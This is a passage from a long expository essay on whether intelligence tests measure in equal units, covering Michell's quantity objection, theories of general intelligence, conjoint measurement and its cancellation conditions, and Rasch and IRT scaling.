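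He is almost as critical of the version based on causal bases, which holds that an attribute cannot be a quantity if different mechanisms produce its different levels. Tannery appealed to this idea when he said that warmth and pain involve different nerves. But many attributes have more than one possible cause. Some objects are fragile because of their irregular atomic structure, others because the bonds between their molecules are weak. One animal may be fitter than its rivals because it has longer legs, another because it sees better. A rule that excluded all such attributes from measurement would be hard to justify. So if people were found to reach the same intelligence score through different brain processes, that would not by itself show that intelligence has no amounts.

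In the conceivability version of the argument, von Kries thought that anyone who considered the matter impartially would find it impossible to think of sensations as adding up. But Fechner had considered it at length and had no such difficulty. Larroulet Philippi says that a critic needs to explain why nobody should think of an attribute as a quantity, and that it isn't enough to report that he can't.

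That leaves homogeneity, the version Michell defends, which says that differences in an attribute must be of the same kind before anyone can compare their sizes. Larroulet Philippi accepts this requirement but finds it hard to apply. Tannery called warmth and pain entirely different, but said the sensations between them differ less in kind. If homogeneity comes in degrees, critics still need to say how much of it a quantity requires.

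He knows of only one recent attempt to explain how an attribute could have order without amounts, which is Michell's, and he finds three problems with it. First, Michell remarks that there is no homogeneous "stuff" called independence, but he replies that many quantities are not stuff either, including gravitational force and, on the modern understanding, temperature.

Michell's account may rule out the order as well as the amounts. If independence in daily life is just a set of abilities, one person is more independent than another only when the first can do everything the second can and something else besides. Suppose one woman can climb stairs but not bathe alone, and another can bathe alone but not climb stairs. Neither is more independent, but they are not equally independent either. With twelve activities there are 4,096 possible combinations, and only 13 of them fit a single fixed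 order of loss. Michell could accept this, since he has suggested that two people who solve different questions may simply have different abilities. But then IQ would lack a complete order as well as equal units, because for many pairs of people there would be no fact about who is more intelligent.

The third problem is the most important for the debate. Most psychometricians who hope to measure ability regard it as an unobserved cause of the skills a test samples, not as the skills themselves. A cause that varies in only one way can have very different effects. Warming ice by a few degrees can turn it into water, though degrees at the melting point are the same kind as any others. Michell himself discusses this case, and says that whether a substance is solid or liquid depends on its other properties as well as its temperature, so the change of state is not a difference within temperature.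 A psychometrician could likewise say that Clara's new method comes from a greater amount of ability combined with the right teaching.

Michell can reply that physicists know what temperature is apart from its effects, while psychologists define mathematical ability as whatever causes mathematical behaviour. Nobody has explained how more of a single uniform thing would produce a new strategy. This is a serious gap in the psychometricians' theory, but such a thing could still exist. Larroulet Philippi concludes that the quantity objection is not a sufficient reason for optimists to give up hope of measuring human attributes in equal units. He also thinks the burden of proof is now on them, because claiming that a hidden quantity lies behind the scores is much easier than finding evidence of one.

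### Thermometers and earthquakes

Optimists often point to the history of temperature. The earliest instruments, thermoscopes, showed only whether one thing was hotter than another. Thermometers with numbered scales followed, but in the early nineteenth century the French chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac still complained that the belief that their equal divisions marked equal differences in temperature was "not founded on any well decided fact". The philosophers Hasok Chang and David Sherry have described how scientists eventually justified that belief, gradually rather than by a single experiment. Scientists proposed relations between temperature and other quantities, protected their instruments from disturbances such as changes in air pressure, and used the readings to make predictions that were approximately right.

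Scientists had to develop the theory and the instruments together because each depended on the other. For example, someone could check whether a thermometer's degrees are equal by mixing equal amounts of water at 20 and 40 degrees. A reading of 30 supports the scale only if a given amount of heat warms water by the same amount at every temperature, and checking that requires a thermometer. Scientists could escape this circle only by improving the theory and the instruments until they agreed with each other and with other evidence.

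Stenner, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Causal Rasch models*, use this history against Michell. They write that "in no case was an attribute born quantitative", and that scientists have often turned an apparent order into a quantity, whereas no confirmed quantity has later proved to be only an order. Michell rightly answers that temperature's success does not show that every attribute with degrees is a quantity. Michell notes that people also speak of more rigorous arguments, more romantic songs and more secure prisons, and that a closer look at prisons might show that the levels of security consist of different kinds of precaution. The historical record is also a biased sample, since histories of measurement mostly cover attributes that scientists succeeded in measuring. Temperature does show that an attribute's apparent lack of uniformity is weak evidence against its being a quantity,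 because the medieval critics found heat as varied as Michell finds ability.

Larroulet Philippi thinks earthquakes are a better comparison for psychology. Like mental processes, they are complex and hard to reach, and experiments on them are of little help. Older measures such as the Mercalli scale combined how many people felt the shaking, how badly it damaged buildings and what it did to the ground, a mixture as diverse as the questions on an IQ test. In 1935 the American seismologist Charles Richter instead used a single effect, the largest movement recorded by one type of seismometer. He treated magnitude as the cause of whatever variation in that movement remained after allowing for other factors, mainly distance.

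Richter's definition of magnitude implied predictions that could have failed. Readings from instruments in different places should give the same magnitude for the same earthquake, after correction for distance. The ratio between the movements recorded for two earthquakes should also be the same at every distance. He limited his data to Southern California to keep other factors roughly constant. When he and Beno Gutenberg tried to extend the scale to other regions, problems emerged, and seismologists developed better scales in response.

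The closest parallel in mental testing is the Lexile scale of reading ability, which Stenner's company developed. Its makers predict a passage's difficulty from sentence length and word rarity, without first collecting readers' answers. Stenner and colleagues propose a test of whether the units are equal. If a passage becomes 100 Lexiles harder and a reader improves by 100 Lexiles, the reader's success rate should stay the same, for beginners and experts alike. Numbers in the same order but with random gaps would fail this test. Stenner and colleagues call it a conjecture that passing the test would make reading ability a quantity. Larroulet Philippi does not think the Lexile programme has succeeded yet, but he regards it as the right kind of effort, and a rare one. Critics he cites say that most psychometricians apply standard models to whatever data they have and seldom use the results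 to revise a theory.

### What would general intelligence be?

A programme like Richter's needs a hypothesis about the cause behind the observations. For IQ, the obvious candidate is g, the general factor. But *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) points out that g is a mathematical consequence of the correlations among tests. Whenever every test in a set correlates positively with every other, factor analysis can extract a single factor that correlates positively with them all. A common cause would explain the positive correlations, but so would several other arrangements, and these explanations have different implications for units.

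If g is a common cause, it exists in people whether or not anyone tests them. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, explain that any suitable set of tests would then measure the same g, and adding tests would only make the estimate more precise. This account best suits an interval scale, because the unit could come from the cause. If g turned out to be the speed at which signals travel between neurons, for example, researchers could express it in metres per second, though they would still have to find out how IQ points relate to that speed. Nobody has identified such a cause. Kovacs and Conway call the condition of the brain's white matter, the fibres that connect its regions, a promising candidate, but it explains only about 10% of the variation in g.

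Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues showed in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006) how a general factor could appear without a common cause. They compared the mind to a lake. If lakes with cleaner water also had more fish and a greater variety of plants, a factor analysis would produce a general factor of lake quality, but ecologists would probably explain the pattern by how water, plants and fish affect each other. Mental abilities might similarly help each other grow. For instance, a better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, which make memory more efficient.

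In their model, known as mutualism, each mental process i has a level xᵢ that grows from near zero towards a limit. The process has a limit of its own, Kᵢ, which may reflect the size or speed of the neural system involved, and the number Mᵢⱼ gives the help it receives from process j. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

where the sum covers all the other processes. The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 processes each, and drew every person's limits independently, so that a high limit for one process implied nothing about the others. When the processes did not help each other, their final levels were uncorrelated. When every Mᵢⱼ was 0.05, the correlations were about 0.5 and a single factor fitted the data well. A simulation in which the limits were correlated from the start, as a common cause would make them, gave almost the same picture.

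In this equation, the processes correlate because raising the limit of one raises the level of all of them. If all 16 limits are 3, every process ends at a level of 12. If one person's limit for memory is 4, memory ends at about 13.1 and every other process at about 12.2. Someone whose extra unit is in language has the same average but a different profile. Both have a higher g than a person with no extra unit, but there is no single ingredient they both have more of.

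Mutualism still needs quantities because it gives each process a level that can grow and be added and multiplied. Van der Maas and colleagues note that biologists can count animals but nobody can count a mental process, so they assume that a test score exists for each process. The quantity objection therefore applies to the separate abilities instead of to g.

Kovacs and Conway have another explanation, process overlap theory. They argue that tests of different abilities use some of the same executive processes, such as those that keep attention on a task and protect memories from interference. A spatial puzzle also uses spatial processes, and a vocabulary test uses verbal ones. Different tests may use different combinations of executive processes, so their scores can correlate even if no single process is involved in all of them.

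These executive processes act as a bottleneck. According to *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, the theory allows strength in one verbal process to make up for weakness in another, but does not allow this for executive processes. If someone's attention lapses on half the questions of a spatial test, then in the simplest case no amount of spatial skill will raise the score above 50%. An average or weighted sum has no such ceiling, because a high enough value on one part can always offset a low value on another. If the theory is right, a sum of subtest scores misdescribes how abilities combine.

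Process overlap theory also suggests that IQ points may represent different things at different levels. Kovacs and Conway (2019) cite evidence that correlations between tests are weaker among people of higher ability. They explain this by proposing that weak executive processes limit performance on every kind of test, while people with strong ones differ mainly in specific skills. The step from 85 to 100 would then reflect general processes more than the step from 130 to 145. This is close to Michell's idea of a heterogeneous order, but unlike his argument from the content of test questions, it rests on a pattern that researchers can check in the data.

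### If g is an index

Both mutualism and process overlap theory imply that g is an index, a summary of many things rather than their cause. Kovacs and Conway compare it to socioeconomic status, which combines income, education and occupation but doesn't cause them. Van der Maas and colleagues compare it to the Dow Jones stock index and say no way of weighting the parts is universally best. The choice is practical, and a good reason to choose one set of weights is that it predicts success at school or work. They suggest an index could even include the number of books a person owns.

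The weights in an index determine how much a point on each part adds to the total, so they can change who ranks higher as well as the size of the gap. Suppose one person scores 120 in vocabulary and 100 in reasoning, and another scores 100 and 115. With equal weights, the first person has the higher average, 110 against 107.5. If reasoning counts twice as much as vocabulary, the second person does, 110 against about 107. An index has equal units only if each part has equal units and its users accept a fixed trade-off between the parts. If a test maker chose the weights to predict income, a point could stand for a fixed amount of predicted income, but that would not show that people's intelligence differed by equal amounts.

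This doesn't make IQ arbitrary. Kovacs and Conway cite a study in which sufficiently diverse test batteries produced general factors that correlated almost perfectly, so the choice of tests matters less than the two-test example suggests. But as with the Woodcock-Johnson weights, a near-perfect correlation does not show that the factors' points are evenly spaced.

Researchers have not settled which account of g is correct. Kovacs and Conway report that no statistical method can distinguish a common cause from the older sampling theory, which holds that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping samples of many independent processes. They favour overlap partly because brain damage can harm verbal ability but leave spatial ability intact, or the reverse. Defenders of g can answer that the damage affects only specific abilities. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*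 allows that a common cause, overlapping processes and abilities that strengthen one another may all contribute.

If g is mainly an index, researchers who want equal units should look for them in narrower abilities first. Van der Maas and colleagues think that working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, may depend on specific, identifiable brain processes even if g does not. A narrower ability would still have to pass the tests that temperature passed, and Michell could still ask whether its levels differ in kind. But researchers could vary the demands of a memory task one at a time and see how performance changes, which is much harder with the full range of abilities an IQ test covers.

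## How could equal units be found in test performance?

Suppose a psychologist tests a narrow ability, such as working memory, with tasks of several difficulties. To find equal units, she would need evidence that differences in ability add, but she can't lay two abilities end to end like rods. In 1964 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published a way round this problem, called conjoint measurement. The French economist Gérard Debreu had independently proved a similar result in 1960. Luce (1996) recalls in *The Ongoing Dialog between Empirical Science and Measurement Theory* that the motive was to extend measurement to the behavioural and social sciences, where ways of physically combining things seemed scarce.

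The theory applies when two factors jointly affect an outcome, and it uses only the order of the outcomes. In testing, the factors are the test-taker and the question, and the outcome is the rate of success. Nobody has to assume beforehand that any of the three is a quantity. If the order of the success rates fits a particular pattern, then differences in ability can be added together, and so can differences in difficulty.

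### Comparing gaps in ability with gaps in difficulty

Suppose that novices, intermediates and experts answer some hard questions and some easy ones. Intermediates get 40% of the hard questions right, and novices get 40% of the easy ones right, so the intermediates' lead in ability over the novices exactly offsets the difference in difficulty. Experts get 60% of the hard questions right, and intermediates get 60% of the easy ones right, so the experts' lead over the intermediates offsets the same difference. The two leads are therefore equal.

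Ranking people cannot show that two separate gaps are equal, but here the same questions can be used to measure both gaps. Measurement theorists call a series of levels with equal gaps, like the three groups here, a standard sequence. *Representational Measurement Theory* compares such a sequence to the centimetre marks on a ruler.

Luce also describes how to add two different gaps. Suppose a starting group gets 20% on a starting question, group A gets 40% and group B gets 30%. To add B's lead to A's, a researcher finds an easier question on which the starting group gets 30%, so the question's extra easiness matches B's lead. The researcher then gives this question to group A. If A gets 55%, any group that gets 55% on the starting question has a lead equal to A's and B's combined.

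The result should not depend on which lead the researcher converts into easiness. If she instead finds a question on which the starting group gets 40% and gives it to group B, that group should also get 55%. This requirement, known as the Thomsen condition, corresponds to Hölder's rule that the order of adding does not matter. If group B got 50% instead, the leads would not add.

### The cancellation conditions

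Exact matches are rare in real data, so researchers mostly work with inequalities. Let P(i,j) be the success rate of group i on question j, numbering the groups from the weakest and the questions from the hardest. The table is additive if there are numbers a for ability and e for easiness, and some order-preserving rescaling f, such that

f(P(i,j)) = aᵢ + eⱼ

The cancellation conditions are patterns of order that every additive table must have. The simplest is independence, also called single cancellation. If one group does better than another on any question, it must do better on all of them, and if one question is easier than another for any group, it must be easier for every group. In symbols, if P(2,1) > P(1,1), then P(2,j) > P(1,j) for every question j, because a₂ + e₁ exceeds a₁ + e₁ only if a₂ exceeds a₁, and then a₂ + eⱼ exceeds a₁ + eⱼ for every j. A test that mixed questions about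 cricket and baseball would probably violate independence if English and American children took it, because each group would do better on its own country's sport.

Independence establishes only that the groups and the questions have an order. Double cancellation tests whether their differences add:

if P(2,1) ≥ P(1,2) and P(3,2) ≥ P(2,3), then P(3,1) ≥ P(1,3)

The opening inequality means that group 2's lead over group 1 at least makes up for facing question 1 instead of the easier question 2. The next means that group 3's lead over group 2 at least makes up for facing question 2 instead of question 3. If leads and steps in difficulty both add, group 3's lead over group 1 must make up for facing question 1 instead of question 3. The algebra takes two lines:

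(a₂ + e₁) + (a₃ + e₂) ≥ (a₁ + e₂) + (a₂ + e₃)

a₃ + e₁ ≥ a₁ + e₃

The terms a₂ and e₂ appear on both sides and cancel, which gives the condition its name. The following invented table satisfies independence but not double cancellation.

| | Question 1 (hardest) | Question 2 | Question 3 (easiest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (weakest) | .10 | .20 | .55 |
| Group 2 | .25 | .40 | .60 |
| Group 3 (strongest) | .50 | .65 | .80 |

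Every row rises from left to right and every column from top to bottom, so the groups and questions each have a consistent order. Group 2 gets .25 on question 1, more than group 1's .20 on question 2. Group 3 gets .65 on question 2, more than group 2's .60 on question 3. Group 3 should therefore get at least as much on question 1 as group 1 gets on question 3, but group 3 gets .50 and group 1 gets .55.

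Rescaling cannot fix this. Squaring the rates, taking their logarithms or converting them to the normal curve would still leave .25 above .20, .65 above .60 and .50 below .55, and no sums can produce that order. The right rescaling can remove other departures from addition. If an easier question raises one group's rate from .10 to .20 and another's from .30 to .60, the gains are 10 and 30 percentage points, but they are equal on a logarithmic scale because both rates double.

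A failure does not prove that ability isn't quantitative. If Question 3 is a true-or-false item, the weakest group's .55 is little better than guessing, and the table would reflect the question's format more than ability. The failure could also be due to chance. With 100 people in each group, a rate of .50 has a standard error of about .05, as large as the gap that causes the failure.

### What order can establish

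If group 1 had scored .45 on question 3 instead of .55, the table would be additive. Abilities of 0, 3 and 8 and easiness values of 0, 2 and 6 would fit it. Their sums are 0, 2 and 6 in the top row, 3, 5 and 9 in the middle row, and 8, 10 and 14 in the bottom row. These sums rank in the same order as the nine success rates.

If the corrected table is additive, it also shows which gap in ability between the groups is larger. Group 1 scored higher on question 3 (.45) than group 2 did on question 2 (.40), so the step in easiness from question 2 to question 3 is larger than group 2's lead over group 1. Group 3 scored higher on question 2 (.65) than group 2 did on question 3 (.60), so group 3's lead over group 2 is larger than that step. Group 3's lead over group 2 is therefore larger than group 2's lead over group 1, which a ranking of the three groups could not have shown.

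The table does not show how much larger the upper gap is. Abilities of 0, 3 and 102, with easiness values of 0, 2 and 100, give sums in the same order. A table without ties never fixes the relative sizes of the gaps exactly, because the numbers can change slightly without changing the order of the sums. *Unique finite conjoint measurement* studies when a finite table does determine its scale, which requires enough exact ties between cells.

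A three-by-three table is also an easy test to pass. Of the 42 ways to rank nine different success rates that keep every row and column in order, only six violate double cancellation. If all 42 were equally likely, a table with no additive structure behind it would still pass six times out of seven. Larger tables are much more demanding because they contain many three-by-three tests of double cancellation. A table of four groups and four questions contains 16, and a five-by-five table contains 100.

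Larger tables must also satisfy stronger conditions. The logician Dana Scott showed in 1964 that the cancellation conditions form a hierarchy, and that a finite table is additive if and only if it satisfies all of them. Each condition compares pairs of cells, with every group and every question appearing equally often on the left and on the right. In an additive table the two sides then have equal totals, so if the left-hand cell is larger in one comparison, it must be smaller in another. Independence uses two comparisons and double cancellation uses three.

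Triple cancellation uses four groups and four questions. In one case, if P(2,1) ≥ P(1,2), P(1,4) ≥ P(2,3) and P(3,2) ≥ P(4,1), then P(3,4) ≥ P(4,3). In terms of gaps, the three conditions mean that the step from question 3 to question 4 is at least as large as group 2's lead over group 1. That lead is at least as large as the step from question 1 to question 2, which is at least as large as group 4's lead over group 3. The first gap must therefore be at least as large as the last, which gives P(3,4) ≥ P(4,3). A table could pass every test of double cancellation and still fail this one.

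### The theorem

Luce and Tukey needed two further conditions to get from a finite table to a full scale. One of them, solvability, requires levels of ability and difficulty to be fine enough to produce exact matches. For example, if an intermediate gets 40% on a hard question, there must be some level of ability at which people get 40% on an easy one. The procedure for adding leads relied on this condition whenever the researcher looked for a matching question or group.

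The Archimedean condition requires that no gap be infinitely larger than another, so enough small steps will exceed any large one. It would fail if, for example, no increase in finger-counting speed could make up for not understanding place value.

Neither condition can be tested directly with finite data. If no group in a study matches a given rate exactly, a group that the researchers did not sample might. If a thousand small steps fall short of a large gap, a million might cover it. Scott's hierarchy gives an indirect test, because larger tables allow researchers to test higher conditions. But passing at one size never guarantees that a larger table would pass.

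If all the conditions hold, and both factors make some difference to success, the theorem says that numbers a and e exist such that

P(i,j) ≥ P(k,l) if and only if aᵢ + eⱼ ≥ aₖ + eₗ

This is the representation part of the theorem, and its conclusion is that the scale exists. The uniqueness part says that any other numbers that work in the same way, a′ and e′, must have the form

a′ = αa + β and e′ = αe + γ, with α > 0

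These are the transformations that Stevens allowed for an interval scale. A researcher can choose the zero of each scale and a single unit for both. The unit must be shared so that a gap in ability that matches a gap in easiness still matches it after rescaling. Luce notes that the mathematical psychologist David Krantz soon reduced the proof to the one for quantities that people can physically add. The conjoint scale therefore has the same mathematical basis as the length scale for rods, with solvability taking the place of physically joining the rods.

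The theorem could settle whether IQ points are equal units for a particular set of questions. Suppose a table fine enough to determine abilities gave three groups abilities of 0, 3 and 8. Multiplying these by 5 and adding 100 gives 100, 115 and 140. If the groups' average IQs were instead 100, 115 and 130, IQ points would not be equal amounts of that ability, even though both scales rank the groups in the same order.

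Raising 2 to the power of each ability value turns 0, 3 and 8 into 1, 8 and 256. These numbers represent the same abilities equally well if a researcher also raises 2 to the power of each easiness value and multiplies instead of adding. Equal differences on the additive scale then become equal ratios, so the additive scale is unique only among scales that combine by addition. Luce says that scientists need not use an additive scale just because one exists. In special relativity, velocities don't simply add, and two velocities of half the speed of light combine to make 0.8 of it. Physicists could use a different measure that does add, but they keep distance divided by time because it fits better with their other laws. On both the additive and multiplicative scales of ability, the same gaps make up for a given difference in difficulty, and in this sense conjoint measurement can find equal gaps.

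### Can psychologists control the factors?

The theory assumes that somebody can produce a suitable table. Günter Trendler, a critic of psychological measurement, argued in 2009 that psychologists cannot, because they cannot manipulate and control mental phenomena well enough. A physicist can keep a wire at a constant temperature while changing the voltage, but a psychologist who changes the number of digits someone has to remember cannot set the person's memory to a chosen level or remove the effects of fatigue, mood and practice.

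For ability tests, this problem affects the rows of the table. A person usually answers each question only once, so researchers have to estimate success rates from groups, often of people with the same total score. But Beaujean and Parkin pointed out that people can reach the same total by answering different questions correctly. If a row contains people with different skills, averaging their results may produce a violation or hide one that would appear at a single level of ability.

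Trendler made a more general case in "Conjoint measurement undone" (2019), whose abstract Gelman (2019) reproduces in *Controversies in the theory of measurement in mathematical psychology*. He argues that conjoint measurement is "practically useless" because nobody can determine amounts of a quantity like density without using other quantities as indicators. To compare the densities of two metals, for example, a chemist needs their masses and volumes. If the same is true of ability, researchers need measurements of other quantities before they can measure it, and conjoint measurement loses its advantage over the ordinary methods of physics.

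In *Farewell to Conjoint Measurement*, part of a 2011 online exchange, Trendler argued that passing tests of order never yields a measurement, because a researcher still has to construct a standard sequence, a series of equal steps in the attribute. He considered the tests superfluous, since anyone who can construct such a sequence can look directly for constants in a law, as physicists do, and discover that an attribute is measurable while measuring it. Andrew Kyngdon, who has applied conjoint measurement to test data, replied that the physicists' method needs basic quantities such as length and mass, and that nobody has made a convincing case for a psychological equivalent. Trendler answered that this does not make conjoint measurement a useful alternative.

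Michell (2019) replied in *Conjoint measurement underdone* that Trendler confuses standard sequences, which people construct, with series of equal magnitudes, which a quantitative attribute contains whether or not anyone has identified them. Conjoint measurement presupposes only the magnitudes. This is a good defence of using the theory to test whether ability is a quantity, since the corrected table above passed without any standard sequence. It is a weaker defence of using the theory to measure ability, because the same table is consistent with an upper gap anywhere from slightly larger than the lower one to many times its size. A researcher would need exact matches or a much finer table to narrow that range.

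*The cat came back* (2012) argues that Trendler makes a similar mistake about control, confusing what must be true with what a researcher must know. For instance, if distractions affect all the cells of a table equally, the order of the success rates can be right even if nobody has recorded the distractions. One reader of Gelman's post objected that if measurement required perfectly identical conditions, physicists could not measure anything either. The theory also requires researchers only to identify levels of ability, not to create them. These replies weaken the claim that control is impossible in principle, but they do not show how to identify people with the same level of ability independently of their test scores, which is still an unsolved problem for IQ.

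Krantz and the psychologist Thomas Wallsten disagreed more broadly in their comment on Trendler's 2019 article. They said Trendler was obviously wrong to claim that nobody had established an interval or ratio scale in psychology by any means. They cited published applications of conjoint measurement, scales built from how often people choose one stimulus over another, and the measurement of perceived colour. Most of these cases concern perception or choice, where an experimenter can set the light, sound or gamble precisely. Even there, results have varied. Early experiments on how loudness combines across the two ears rejected double cancellation, while later ones, using the equivalent Thomsen condition, supported addition. These cases count against Trendler's claim about psychology as a whole, but they don't establish equal units for ability.

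*"Are psychological attributes quantitative?" is not an empirical question* objects to both sides, arguing that Michell and Trendler do not go far enough because nobody can give that question a concrete form without misusing language. The cancellation conditions seem to answer this objection, since anyone can write down in advance a table of success rates that would violate them. A critic could still say that such a table describes performance, and that it is a conceptual mistake to call its rows amounts of intelligence.

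### Why so little changed

Luce expected conjoint measurement to become standard textbook material in quantitative psychology soon after 1964, but it did not. In a 1992 article on "the revolution that never happened", Norman Cliff put much of this down to the difficult mathematics, while Michell puts much of it down to Stevens's definition. Kyngdon also blames the theory's inventors, who wrote in the language of set theory and did little to persuade other psychologists. He says psychometricians dismissed the theory because it left no room for chance, when they could have developed the statistics it needed. Suitable statistical methods became available only around 2001. Researchers who did apply the theory usually checked data they had already collected, and Kyngdon thinks they should have used it to design their experiments.

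Krantz and Wallsten shared the disappointment, but they think the original hopes were unrealistic. People measured lengths and weights successfully long before Helmholtz and Hölder wrote down axioms for doing so. For Krantz and Wallsten, the main benefit of axioms is to make hidden assumptions explicit, so that when a scale fails, the false axiom often shows why. This is a fair account of physics, where measurement already worked. It is less reassuring for intelligence testing, because testers had no independent success to justify their hidden assumption that differences in ability add.

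The theory had more influence on the study of decisions than on psychometrics. Krantz used it in the formal proof behind prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of how people choose between risky options. Luce credits it with helping to start "a cottage industry of business applications", in which market researchers estimate how customers trade off product features such as price and quality. Most psychometricians preferred models that assume addition from the start and allow for chance errors, including the Rasch model, a probabilistic relative of conjoint measurement.

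## Do the Rasch model and item response theory give equal units?

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published his model in 1960, four years before Luce and Tukey's theorem. He meant it for real test data, in which people sometimes miss questions well within their ability and solve questions well beyond it. Psychometricians have since scored many of the best-known school tests with IRT models, but they disagree about what kind of scale the models produce. Ballou (2009) reviewed their opinions in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* and found that some consider the ability scores an interval scale, some consider them ordinal, some think the choice of scale is arbitrary, and some are unsure.

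### The case for equal units

The argument for equal units is easiest to follow in terms of odds. Rasch's formula for the chance of success can be rewritten as

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, so one extra unit of ability adds 1 to the log-odds on every question, whatever its difficulty. Suppose Dan has an ability of 0 and Eve an ability of 1.

| Question | Difficulty | Dan's chance | Eve's chance | Dan's odds | Eve's odds |
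|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1 | 73% | 88% | 2.72 | 7.39 |
| Middling | 0 | 50% | 73% | 1.00 | 2.72 |
| Hard | 2 | 12% | 27% | 0.135 | 0.368 |

Eve's advantage is 15 percentage points on the easy and hard questions and 23 on the medium one, but her odds of answering correctly are 2.72 times Dan's on every question.

This makes it possible to compare two people without knowing how hard the questions were. Among the questions that only one of Eve and Dan answers correctly, Eve will be right 2.72 times as often as Dan, whether the questions are easy or hard, because the difficulty appears in both people's odds and cancels in the ratio. Rasch called this property specific objectivity.

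A similar cancellation explains why testers can use the total score. Suppose someone answers exactly one of two questions correctly, and the questions differ in difficulty by two units. The odds that it was the easier one are 7.39 to 1, whatever the person's ability. Which question they solved therefore adds no evidence about their ability beyond the number of right answers. Perline, Wright and Wainer, in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (1979), note that no other model has this property. It allows researchers to treat everyone with the same total as having the same ability, and so to form the groups that a conjoint table needs. If people with the same total have different skills, as Beaujean and Parkin warned, then the Rasch model is false for that test.

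Perline and colleagues also pointed out that Rasch's formula is a case of additive conjoint measurement, because the log-odds of success are the sum of ability and easiness (−b). So when the model holds, ability and easiness are on interval scales with a common unit. To check whether the logistic curve was responsible for the spacing, they reanalysed Rasch's results from about 1,100 Danish military recruits. Their computer program searched for the order-preserving change to the success rates that made them most nearly additive. Its ability estimates correlated .99 with Rasch's, and the relationship was almost a straight line. This is good evidence that the logistic curve was a reasonable choice for that test, but it doesn't show how closely the recruits' answers satisfied the cancellation conditions.

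### Questions that discriminate unequally

Questions on real tests usually differ in discrimination. The two-parameter model allows for this by giving each question its own slope, α:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α(θ − b)

In the two-parameter model, two questions can have the same difficulty of 0 but slopes of 1 and 2. Someone with an ability of −1 then has a 27% chance of answering the first correctly and a 12% chance on the second. For someone with an ability of 1, the chances are 73% and 88%. The steeper question is harder for the weaker person and easier for the stronger one, so the two questions have no single order of difficulty. This violates independence, the simplest cancellation condition. *A Multidimensional Model to Facilitate Within Person Comparison of Attributes* (Davison, Chung and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1977 proof by Hubert Brogden that the probabilities in the Rasch model satisfy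 the conjoint axioms, while those in the two-parameter model do not.

Advocates of the Rasch model conclude that it is the only IRT model with equal units. Linacre (1999) writes in *Is Error Fatal to Interval Measurement?* that Rasch's is the only method of transforming ordinal data that agrees with conjoint measurement. Ballou thinks this goes too far. A theorem in the standard measurement textbook (Krantz, Luce and two colleagues, 1971) covers cases where a third factor multiplies the sum of the other two, as discrimination does. Researchers can sort questions by discrimination, or slope, and scale people within each group of questions. On questions with a slope of 2, moving from an ability of 0 to 1 adds two to the log-odds of a right answer, and so does moving from 1 to 2. On questions with a slope of 1, each move adds one. The two moves are equal on both kinds of question, so unequal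 discrimination does not in itself rule out equal units. But the data have to meet more conditions, and the total score is no longer enough to estimate ability, because a right answer to a steeper question is stronger evidence about ability.

On multiple-choice questions, a person who knows nothing can still guess correctly, so the three-parameter model gives each question a minimum chance of success. If the minimum is 25%, an increase in ability from four units below a question's difficulty to three units below raises the chance of success from 26% to 29% and multiplies the odds by only 1.12. An increase from three units above to four units above multiplies the odds by 2.70. If all questions had the same slope and the same minimum, the order of the success rates would still depend only on ability minus difficulty, and conjoint measurement could still recover the spacing. Ballou warns that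 when some questions are easier to guess than others, data that look additive may no longer be so once guessing is taken into account.

### Lord's stretched scale

The American psychometrician Frederic Lord showed that even if an IRT model fits perfectly, the spacing of ability is still open to dispute. In *The 'ability' scale in item characteristic curve theory* (1975), he found that harder questions tended to have steeper slopes in six sets of test data. He disliked this pattern and removed it by stretching the ability scale and changing the response function to match.

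The simplest stretch replaces θ with e^θ. If A = e^θ is a person's ability on the new scale and D = e^b is a question's difficulty, the Rasch model becomes

P = A / (A + D)

The table shows three people who answer a question of difficulty 1, for which D is 2.72.

| | Ability θ | Ability e^θ | Chance of success, either formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 0 | 1 | 27% |
| Middle | 1 | 2.72 | 50% |
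| Strongest | 2 | 7.39 | 73% |

Suppose three people have abilities of 0, 1 and 2 on the θ scale. The two gaps between successive abilities are equal on that scale, but on the e^θ scale they are 1.72 and 4.67, so the upper gap is 2.7 times the lower one. For any person and question, the formulas for the two scales give the same chance of a correct answer, so no set of answers, however large, could favour one scale over the other.

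Lord used a more complicated stretch, proportional to −0.27 + 1.1694θ + 0.2252θ² + 0.0286θ³. It turns abilities of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 into about −1.94, −1.24, −0.27, 1.15 and 3.20, so the equal steps become steps that grow from 0.69 to 2.05. In a passage that Ballou quotes, Lord saw "no firm basis for preferring the θ scale to the ω scale", where ω is the stretched version. In 1987 the psychometrician Robert Mislevy made the general point that, for any increasing stretch of ability, an alternative model with adjusted response functions fits exactly as well, so a good fit justifies only an ordinal scale.

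A psychometrician can safely declare that one question's response function is logistic, because this only defines the spacing of the abilities. Whether the other questions then follow logistic curves with the same slope is an empirical matter, and they could easily fail to.

Ballou's answer to Lord builds on this. The stretch preserves everyone's chances of success, but the data also show how the gaps between people compare. In the table, the middle person has the same chance on a question of difficulty 2 as the weakest has on one of difficulty 1, and the strongest person's chance on the harder question likewise equals the middle person's on the easier one. The two leads therefore match. As in conjoint measurement generally, anyone who wants to represent matching leads as equal differences has to use θ or a linear transformation of it, since on the e^θ scale they are equal ratios.

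This defeats the argument that stretching proves IRT scales to be merely ordinal. But Ballou doesn't think it settles which scale represents equal amounts of ability. In his example, factory managers rotate thirty workers among thirty machines and know only how much each pair produces. A measurement theorist finds that the data are additive and calculates an interval scale of productivity. Then an engineer with a stopwatch discovers that output depends only on the share of time the machine is running and the share the worker is paying attention. Suppose three workers pay attention 25%, 50% and 100% of the time. On the engineer's scale, the gap between the second and third workers is twice the gap between the first and second. On the theorist's scale the gaps are equal, because each worker produces twice as much as the one before on any machine. Both scales are correct, and the managers have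 to decide which property they care about.

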